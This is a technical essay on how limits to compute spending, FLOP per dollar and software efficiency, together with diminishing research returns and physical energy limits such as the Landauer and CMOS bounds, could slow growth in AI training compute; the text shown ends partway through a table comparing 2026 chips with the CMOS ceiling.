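# Limits on compute price, software efficiency and spending, and how diminishing returns near them slow AI progress

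## Effective compute and the three factors that make it up

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, which runs very many arithmetic operations over a body of data. The computation used in training is called compute.

Three trends have driven AI progress for more than a decade: developers have spent more money on compute, each dollar has bought more operations, and better algorithms have achieved more with each operation. All three quantities have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar factor every year, but none can do so forever. World economic output limits spending, the laws of thermodynamics constrain chips, and most tasks presumably require some minimum amount of computation, whatever the algorithm. What happens to AI progress when one of these quantities can no longer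 grow at its past pace, and how long beforehand do the effects begin to show?

### The identity

To answer that, forecasters put all three quantities on one scale, which they call effective compute. It rests on a few definitions.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Here, FLOP refers to a count of operations, and FLOP/s means operations per second. Because the counts are so large, forecasters usually use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Growth by a factor of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude.

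FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that one dollar buys over a chip's working life, counting the cost of power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP/s. A year of continuous use therefore yields about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 10^18 per dollar of the chip's price.

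Software efficiency is how much one physical operation achieves relative to one using the algorithms of a base year, so it equals 1 in that year. If a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train with base-year methods takes 10^24 today, software efficiency has risen to 10.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplied the three together:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

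Spending times FLOP per dollar gives physical compute, and software efficiency converts that into base-year terms. A developer who spends $1 billion at 10^18 FLOP per dollar gets 10^27 FLOP. If software efficiency stands at 10, that is worth 10^28 effective FLOP, and a rival stuck with base-year algorithms would need $10 billion to match it. (Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI used the same three factors and put a cap on each, as Epoch AI set out in a summary of her work.)

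Write E for effective compute, M for spending, H for FLOP per dollar and S for software efficiency. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log E = log M + log H + log S, and differentiating with respect to time gives

g(E) = g(M) + g(H) + g(S)

where g is the growth rate. Yearly growth factors multiply, while orders of magnitude per year add.

The spending share is the fraction of economic output spent on AI compute, either in total or for a single training run. World output grows by only a few per cent a year, so nearly all the recent growth in spending has come from a rise in this share, which cannot exceed 100%.

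The identity describes one purchase at one moment. Over time its factors behave a little differently, and GATE models this difference. Better software increases the effective compute of every chip already in a data centre, while better hardware improves only the chips bought from then on.

### How fast each factor is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, covers two of the three factors. Training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about 5× a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown about 3.5× a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. These figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

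The hardware figure is an average of uneven growth. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to dominate the market. The 90% confidence interval for the trend runs from 36% to 66%. The estimate uses purchase prices and peak speeds from specification sheets, so it leaves out power and differs slightly from FLOP per dollar as defined above. It also partly reflects profit margins. Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold at the end of 2025.

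Spending is growing faster at leading AI developers than across the industry. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* put the growth in capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7× growth in spending by the 1.49× yearly growth in compute per dollar gives about 2.5×, which matches the yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Leading developers can outgrow the industry only while their share of its spending rises.

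Software efficiency is by far the least certain of the three. The simplest way to estimate it is to fix a level of capability and measure how fast the training compute of successive models that reach it falls. With so few models to compare, the estimate can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which annualises to an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses a statistical method instead. It estimates how much capability rises with compute among models that share a training recipe, and attributes the remaining improvement to algorithms. For the models with the best algorithms of their time, it finds a gain of about 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. The result depends on which family of models is used to estimate the relationship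 between compute and capability.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) surveys such estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately cautious 3×.

### When one factor stops

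The table gives the yearly growth of effective compute if spending on the largest training runs levels off while the other two factors grow as before, and in similar cases. Orders of magnitude per year are in brackets. The starting growth rates are 3.5× a year for spending and 1.49× a year for FLOP per dollar, with both a low and a high figure for software.

| | Software at 3× a year | Software at 10× a year |
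|---|---|---|
| All three factors grow | 15.6× (1.19) | 52× (1.72) |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5× (0.65) | 15× (1.17) |
| FLOP per dollar stops growing | 10.5× (1.02) | 35× (1.54) |
| Software efficiency stops growing | 5.2× (0.72) | 5.2× (0.72) |

If software efficiency grows 3× a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes two and a half years while all three factors grow, and about 4.6 years once spending is flat. If it grows 10× a year, the same gain takes 1.7 years while all three grow and 2.6 years once spending is flat. The end of spending growth would therefore slow the total pace by nearly half in the first case and by a little under a third in the second. Which estimate is right depends on the growth rate of software efficiency, the factor that researchers have measured least well.

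Growth continues in both cases, because a factor that stops growing keeps its level while the others keep rising. Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for the cost of running AI systems. They multiply three factors, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, to get 11.25× a year, which they round down to 10×. Without any growth in investment, the compute cost of a fixed workload would still fall by at least 4× a year, and a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

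This arithmetic assumes that the factors do not depend on one another, but they probably do, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which experimental compute is the input to algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. They grant that their assumption about algorithmic progress is contestable, but if it is even partly right, the table overstates the growth that remains when spending stops.

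### Ceilings, slowdowns and kinds of limit

A ceiling is a level that a factor can approach but not pass, while a slowdown is a fall in the factor's growth rate. People often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further deceleration, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Despite this marked slowdown, the industry has not reached a maximum and still adds more capacity each year than the year before. Frictions alone can slow growth in this way. In GATE, the cost of new compute rises more than proportionally with the speed of the build-out, partly because a chip factory takes roughly two years to build. A buyer who builds more slowly can still end up with as many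 chips. A factor can also grow at full speed when it is close to its ceiling, so fast growth today is poor evidence that the ceiling is far away.

Ceilings also differ in what could move them. Some are set by physics, such as the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit of information, which neither spending nor legislation can change. Mathematics limits software in a similar way. For many standard algorithms, running time already grows with problem size as slowly as theory allows.

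Economic limits are softer, because a large enough payoff from AI would raise them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It argues that leading developers could not keep expanding their compute 4× a year from that base for long unless AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

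A government could also impose a limit by forbidding training runs above some number of FLOP. This would cap physical compute, but effective compute could keep growing as algorithms improved. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3× to 60× a year and concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. Even at 3× a year, a run just under a fixed threshold would have 81 times as much effective compute after four years.

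A ceiling stops a factor's growth once the factor reaches it, but it can also slow growth much earlier. FLOP per dollar and software efficiency grow through research, which may yield less as the possible improvements run out. GATE models this by multiplying the growth rate by a damping factor between 1 and 0, equal to the fraction of the original distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude, that remains. If the ceiling starts four orders of magnitude away, growth drops to three quarters of its undamped rate after the first order of magnitude and to half after the second.

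That formula is a modelling choice that Epoch AI did not fit to data. Whether something like it is true matters a good deal, because if damping starts straight away, even a distant ceiling is already slowing progress. If research instead keeps its full productivity until the last improvement, the ceiling doesn't affect any forecast that ends before the factor reaches it.

### What the measure leaves out

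Effective compute has no term for data. Davidson lists this as a limitation of his framework, and Epoch AI does the same for GATE. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats data as a separate driver of progress and reports that training datasets have grown about 2.5× a year.

In practice, software efficiency is a residual that includes anything that raises capability without adding physical compute, so better data counts towards it. In its survey of software progress, Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data, including filtered web text and material that other models generate. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its parent model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the figure leaves out the compute used to train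 BERT, and copying a larger model does not by itself advance the frontier. Because the residual includes data, a shortage of good data could slow measured software progress while algorithms were still far from their best, and a proof about the best possible algorithm would not bound the part of the residual that comes from data.

The measure also reduces all algorithmic change to one number. This works only if each innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some important ones do not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the size of frontier models, the paper attributes 88% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent changes. The exact percentage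 is very uncertain because the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

Still, the result suggests that the factors in the identity may not be independent. If much of the software gain appears only because training runs keep getting bigger, flat spending would slow software progress too. Past data would also overstate the returns to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of those returns come from years of rapid compute growth and may include gains that came from scale.

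Finally, a given capability can become cheaper without the best models becoming more capable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that a single scale treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from its output per unit of compute on those tasks. In a simpler example from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), the cost of scoring 50% on a benchmark could fall every year while the best score by any model stays at 75%.

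## Diminishing returns to research, with and without a ceiling

Progress in FLOP per dollar and software efficiency can slow because each improvement takes more work than the last, or because few improvements remain. Progress can continue for as long as research effort keeps growing if improvements are only getting harder to find, but no amount of effort will sustain it if they are running out. Research productivity falls in either case, so a fall alone doesn't show that a ceiling is near.

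### The research production law

For the case without a ceiling, forecasters use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy. *GATE* applies it to hardware and software. For software efficiency S, it reads

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here I is research input per year, in researchers or dollars, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

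The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 32%, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. A positive φ means improvements get harder to find as S rises, which economists call "fishing out". With φ at 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate for the same effort. A negative φ means earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

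The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. Write g for the growth rate of S and n for the growth rate of research input. Taking logarithms of the law and differentiating with respect to time gives

rate of change of log g = λn − φg

Growth is steady when the right-hand side is zero, which means g = (λ/φ) × n. Growth slows if g is above that level, because researchers use up the easy improvements faster than their effort expands, and speeds up if g is below it. For any positive φ, growth therefore settles at λ/φ times the growth of input.

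That ratio is r, the returns to research. When input grows exponentially, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative input doubles once. With r at 1.25 and input growing 20% a year, efficiency grows 25% a year indefinitely, even though each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

Under this law, if research input stops growing, efficiency still rises without limit, but ever more slowly. Its growth rate falls as g0/(1 + φ·g0·t), where g0 is the starting rate and t is time in years. How quickly growth slows depends on φ itself, not only on r. From a start of 30% a year, the growth rate halves in about ten years if φ is 0.32, and in a little over three if φ is 1.

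φ and λ are hard to measure separately. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that one can estimate only the ratio from data in which input and output both grow exponentially. In the standard US series from 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the two exponents. Forecasters therefore know more about growth on a steady path than about how growth would respond if research budgets suddenly stopped rising.

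### Moore's law and the search for ideas

The best-known evidence that φ is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with the resulting growth across industries, products and firms. Effort was rising steeply while growth per researcher fell. The paper's leading example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, put the fall in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8% a year, a rate at which an eighteenfold fall takes about 42 years.

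The same figures imply a high r. In 42 years, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. Davidson fitted a model of this kind to hardware spending and also found about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Chip research became 18 times less productive because chips had become about two million times denser. With λ at 1, the law predicts that fall with a φ of only 0.2 and no ceiling.

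Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects to the word "harder". It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density is a far larger absolute step than the first doubling, so there is no reason to expect it to take the same number of researchers. This is a fair point about language, but it doesn't affect the use of r in forecasts. The factors of effective compute multiply, so forecasts depend on how much research a given percentage gain requires.

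The choice of research input is a more serious problem. Chips improve thanks to work in chemistry, optics and software as well as in chip companies, and a narrow count of researchers in a young field grows much faster than a broad one. Erdil and colleagues tested the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy, and could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity growth (p = 0.13). They think the same criticism applies to Bloom and colleagues' other cases. The r of about 5 for chips is therefore a ratio of two trends, and it is valid as a causal estimate only if the research counted caused the improvement.

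### Estimates for AI software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for several kinds of software, including SAT solvers, linear programming and Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be made true, and linear programming finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints.

| Domain | Period | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 |
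| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

The first four rows are based on very little data. For each domain, the researchers had a single average rate of improvement and used the number of people publishing on the subject as the research input. Stockfish is much better documented, with 255 measurements of playing strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran.

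Stockfish also shows the danger of estimating r by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input, a common shortcut. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23% a year, which would put r at 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. The shortcut is reliable only when growth has settled on its long-run path.

There are few other estimates of r for language models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) took algorithmic efficiency to be tripling every year. Research staff and computing power for experiments were each growing about threefold a year as well, so dividing the log growth of efficiency by that of research input gave an r of about 1. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency, the same calculation gives 2.1. Faster growth in research input would lower r. OpenAI reported in July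 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reached a median of 1.2 through a longer series of adjustments. They started from the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 and doubled it, because more efficient training also allows more capable models. They raised the figure to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 for a world in which compute for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines on which to find new algorithms. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because software would be closer to its ceiling by 2030. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the median is best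 read as a considered guess.

The central figures are less consistent than they look. *GATE* takes its starting r of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues, as Davidson and Houlden did with their starting point. The value of r also depends on how research input is measured. *GATE* measures it in dollars and assumes that doubling spending buys only 0.35 doublings of research labour, so its default r per doubling of spending is 0.44. It applies the same discount to hardware, which lowers r from 5.2 to 1.8, although Davidson had already measured hardware returns against spending.

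### Adding a ceiling

Nothing in the law so far stops S from growing without limit. The damping factor in *GATE*, which multiplies the growth rate, sets a maximum, Smax:

Λ = (log Smax − log S) / (log Smax − log S0)

where S0 is efficiency at the start.

The effect is easiest to see when the undamped growth rate g is constant, as it is on the long-run path of the law without a ceiling. Let L be the remaining distance to the ceiling in natural logarithms, L = ln(Smax/S), and L0 its starting value. Efficiency grows at the rate g × L/L0, and every gain in log S reduces L by the same amount. L therefore shrinks in proportion to itself:

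L(t) = L0 × exp(−g·t/L0)

The growth rate shrinks by the same factor, so it halves every L0 × ln 2/g years.

Suppose the ceiling is 200 times the present level and g is 0.3 a year. L0 is then ln 200, about 5.3, and growth halves in 5.3 × 0.69/0.3, or about 12 years. By then efficiency is about 14 times its starting level (the square root of 200), compared with about 39 times without a ceiling. With the ceiling, efficiency takes about another 24 years to reach 100 times its starting level, which is half the maximum.

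A constant g overstates the slowdown somewhat if research input keeps growing. In the full model, S^(−φ) falls more slowly once S begins to level off, while I^λ rises as before, so the undamped rate slowly rises. S therefore approaches the ceiling faster, but the ceiling stays the same. If φ is 0.32 and input grows just fast enough to sustain 30% growth in S without a ceiling, then with the ceiling, growth in S halves after about 17 years instead of 12.

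Davidson and Houlden apply nearly the same curve to r. Each time software efficiency doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If cumulative research input grows at a constant rate, growth is proportional to r, and the path is identical to the one above. This agreement is not evidence that the shape is right. They say it could be very wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse far from the ceiling if further gains need enormous experiments, or hold up until efficiency is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

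### Three paths to the same ceiling

Two alternatives are a hard stop, in which growth continues at g until efficiency reaches Smax and then ends, and a logistic curve, in which the growth rate is g × (1 − S/Smax). The logistic curve measures the remaining distance to the ceiling in ordinary units instead of orders of magnitude. If efficiency is 14 and the ceiling is 200, software has covered half of the distance in orders of magnitude but only 7% in ordinary units.

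The table uses the same example, with a ceiling of 200 and g = 0.3. Each cell shows the efficiency level, with the yearly growth rate in brackets.

| Year | Hard stop | Logistic | Logarithmic damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 (30%) | 5.9 (29%) | 4.6 (21%) |
| 12 | 37 (30%) | 31 (25%) | 14 (15%) |
| 18 | 200 (0%) | 105 (14%) | 30 (11%) |
| 24 | 200 (0%) | 174 (4%) | 51 (8%) |
| 36 | 200 (0%) | 199 (0.1%) | 100 (4%) |

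The logistic curve stays close to the hard stop for the first dozen years. Logarithmic damping differs from both because it slows growth from the first day. By year 18, efficiency under logarithmic damping is less than a third of the logistic level.

Over a decade or so, the choice of curve can matter more than the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 200 to 2,000 increases efficiency in year 12 from 14 to about 18 under logarithmic damping. Switching to the logistic curve while keeping the ceiling at 200 increases it to 31. A forecast that varies only the ceiling will therefore understate its uncertainty.

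### What evidence could tell the curves apart

All three curves can fit a history of rapid growth, but research productivity can distinguish them. On a plot of the logarithm of research productivity against the logarithm of efficiency, the law without a ceiling gives a straight line that falls with a slope of φ. A ceiling bends the line downwards, and the curves differ in how early the bend begins.

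Logarithmic damping adds 1/L to the slope, which is 0.19 when the ceiling is 200 times the present level, 0.43 when it is ten times and 1.4 when it is twice. The logistic adds 0.005, 0.11 and 1 at the same distances. A hard stop adds nothing until the ceiling is reached. An early bend would therefore favour logarithmic damping. A straight line would be consistent with either a distant ceiling or a hard stop.

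Existing data are too coarse for this test in most fields. For computer vision, the 90% interval that Erdil and colleagues give for φ runs from 0.22 to 4.05, which is too wide to reveal any of these bends. Their standard error for Stockfish is only 0.07, so a series of that quality might reveal a change from 0.19 to 0.43. But Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. A ceiling fitted to the earlier data would have described only the limits of the older method.

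The past pace of progress is weaker evidence about a ceiling. If growth is proportional to the remaining logarithmic distance to the ceiling, it should have been faster when that distance was greater, unless research input was growing more slowly then. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. This counts only slightly against a nearby ceiling that gradually slows progress, because estimates of the current rate alone differ by more than a factor of ten.

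Adding a ceiling to a model can also count the same slowdown twice, because an estimate of r from past data already includes any slowdown the ceiling had caused. If a modeller takes an r of 1.25 (λ = 0.4, φ = 0.32) and adds a damped ceiling 200 times away, the effective φ immediately rises to about 0.51 and r falls to about 0.8. This adjustment is correct only if the ceiling had no influence during the period the data cover.

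### How mature technologies slowed

Physics can limit how far a technology improves without determining how much research each improvement takes. For example, the Landauer limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but the number of engineers needed to halve a chip's energy use depends on which designs exist between today's chips and that limit, and on how hard they are to find.

In support of a gradual decline, Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the others. For the US economy as a whole, estimates of r are about 0.25 to 0.32. But a comparison between fields does not show that r fell within any of them, and chips fit the argument poorly. The Moore's law figures imply an r of about 5 over four decades, and *GATE* quotes an estimate of 5.2 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. The two figures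 use different measures, density and FLOP per dollar, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that r fell as chips improved.

Individual technologies have slowed in different ways. Growth in processor clock speeds slowed abruptly. Speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in the first IBM PC, in 1981, to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, when heat made further increases impractical, and they have not doubled since. The efficiency of silicon solar cells levelled off gradually. The first practical cells, in 1954, converted about 6% of sunlight into electricity, and laboratory cells reached about 25% by the end of the 1990s. They have gained only a few percentage points since, and the theoretical limit for a simple cell is about 29%.

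Inventors kept changing the technology of lighting, so it followed neither pattern. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light among their cases but gave up because they could not construct a single measure of the research that had lowered it, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. A ceiling estimated from the incandescent bulb would have been far too low.

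These histories suggest that the curve for a whole system depends on how its parts combine. Chip designers responded to the limit on clock speed by putting more processors on each chip, so total performance kept growing. If a system has many parts that reach their limits at widely spaced times, its growth will slow gradually even if each part stops abruptly. Logarithmic damping is then a reasonable approximation. If the parts reach their limits at about the same time, something nearer to a hard stop is more likely.

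One part of a system can also limit the gains from improving another. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that runs operations on a chip, which can at most double in speed if it already achieves 50% of the possible speed. They also consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If each takes half of the compute and one can improve no further, cutting the other's compute by a factor of ten raises overall efficiency by a factor of only 1.8, and eliminating it would raise efficiency by a factor of 2. Returns for the whole system can therefore fall sharply while one part is still improving quickly and is far from its own limit.

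## The physical limit on operations per joule

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Its FLOP per joule, the number of operations it performs for each joule of energy, is its speed in FLOP/s divided by its power in watts. Physics limits FLOP per joule. This also limits the hardware factor of effective compute, because even someone who got their chips for free would have to pay for power.

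How much operations per joule can still improve depends on the kind of computer. For any computer that discards information at every step, the thermodynamic limit is a few million times more operations per joule than the best chips of 2026 achieve. For computers that use today's kinds of transistors and wires, the main published estimate puts the limit at a few hundred times what those chips achieve, and the chip industry's own plans include much smaller gains.

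### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so two possible states become one. The bit's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which at temperature T requires them to absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

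At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10^−21 J. Multiplying by ln 2, or 0.693, gives a minimum of about 2.9 × 10^−21 J per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) describes experiments that came close to this limit with a single microscopic particle in a laser trap.

Refrigeration doesn't raise this limit. Erasing a bit at 4 K releases 75 times less heat than at 300 K, but an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move each joule of that heat into a room at 300 K, so the total energy used is the same.

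Converting erasures into FLOP requires an estimate of how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, considers an operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one, erasing 8 of the 16 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10 erasures, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. It estimated that chips in early 2025 achieved about 10^13 FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below that ceiling.

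The figure of 10 erasures assumes a machine that erases its inputs after every operation, but the Landauer limit applies to the information lost over a whole computation, which can be far less. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) analyzes a model that multiplies its input by one fixed number. Apart from rounding, dividing the output by that number recovers the input, so the minimum energy is close to zero. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers takes about two billion operations, but the matrices hold only 16 million bits, so the whole task never requires more than 0.008 erasures per operation. To get near that minimum, a computer would have to avoid erasing its intermediate results, which ordinary chips do constantly. Forethought's number is therefore a ceiling for ordinary, irreversible hardware, and the note says that reversible computing might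 exceed it.

### The limit for CMOS chips

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS, a technology that builds logic out of complementary pairs of transistors, which are tiny switches that a voltage turns on and off. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. They assumed 4-bit operations, because lower precision takes less energy, and added up two costs:

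energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, and the second is the energy used to charge the wires between them. The table gives the range chosen for each quantity.

| Quantity | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 J |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 F |
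| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

**Energy per switch.** The Landauer limit is too low for a working transistor because of thermal noise. The chance that a random fluctuation pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of 40 kT, that is about 4 in 10^18, which sounds safe. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 GHz, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, there would still be about 60 errors a second. A barrier of 60 kT would cut this to one error every three months. The range that Ho and colleagues chose runs from about 7 to 240 kT. The bottom looks too optimistic, since at 7 kT noise would flip roughly one switch in a thousand. (They print the Landauer limit as 4 × 10^−21 J, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the slip is small beside the width of the range.)

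**Switches per operation.** A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit integers needs 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 and assume that only a tenth of them switch in each operation, which gives the minimum of 30 switches. The maximum of 3,000 allows for control circuits and for a larger share of the transistors switching. They check this overhead against the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as the multiplier alone needs.

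**Wires.** Charging and discharging a wire uses energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance per unit length has stayed near 2 × 10^−10 farads per metre since at least 2007 and is hard to lower. Thinner wires would lower it, but they have more resistance and carry signals more slowly. Wider spacing would also lower it, but signals would have to travel further. Better insulators could reduce it by at most a factor of about four. The length of wire per transistor should shrink as transistors do. From the H100's power draw, Ho and colleagues infer about 240 nm of wire per transistor, five times the spacing between transistor gates, and they assume this ratio will hold.

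Voltage matters most because the energy used to switch a transistor is proportional to the voltage squared. Chips now run at about 0.7 V. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 V, but they would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and complex circuits would need so much error correction that it would probably cancel out the energy saved.

Charging and discharging a 240 nm wire at 0.7 V takes about 2.4 × 10^−17 J, or about 8,000 times the Landauer limit, and a chip uses this much energy for nearly every bit it moves. If all the quantities were at the middle of their ranges, this would take about 1/130 as much energy.

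Ho and colleagues leave out leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are off. Leakage once threatened to dominate chips' power use. A chip with 80 billion transistors of the older flat design would lose about 520 W to it, but newer transistors with raised fins leak tens of thousands of times less.

The simulation combines the ranges by repeatedly drawing random values for each quantity, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and allows for unknown correlations between the quantities. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Setting every quantity to its midpoint would give about twice as much. The simulation gives a lower figure because the two energy uses add, so the larger one makes up most of the total in each draw.

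Ho and colleagues then convert the result to 16-bit arithmetic, for which they had data on existing chips. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so they assume energy grows with the square of precision. Going from 4 to 16 bits therefore divides the ceiling by 16, to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so the ceiling is about 207 times higher.

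This ceiling is generous in one respect, because it counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), as much as 500 operations on it. Designers reduce the number of fetches by using each number many times once it is on the chip, but they cannot eliminate them.

### The room left above the chips of 2026

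Nvidia says its newest AI chip, Rubin, performs 35 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second; the headline figure of 50 × 10^15 relies on skipping zeros. MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) puts Rubin's power at 2,300 W. Microsoft's announcement of its own chip, *Maia 200*, gives just over 10 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second within 750 W. heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists 2.3 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second and an estimated 1,000 W for Google's TPU v7. The table uses the square rule to compare these chips with the CMOS ceiling at the same precision.

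| Chip | Precision | FLOP per joule | Ceiling | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310× |
| Maia 200 | 4-bit | 1.3 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 350× |
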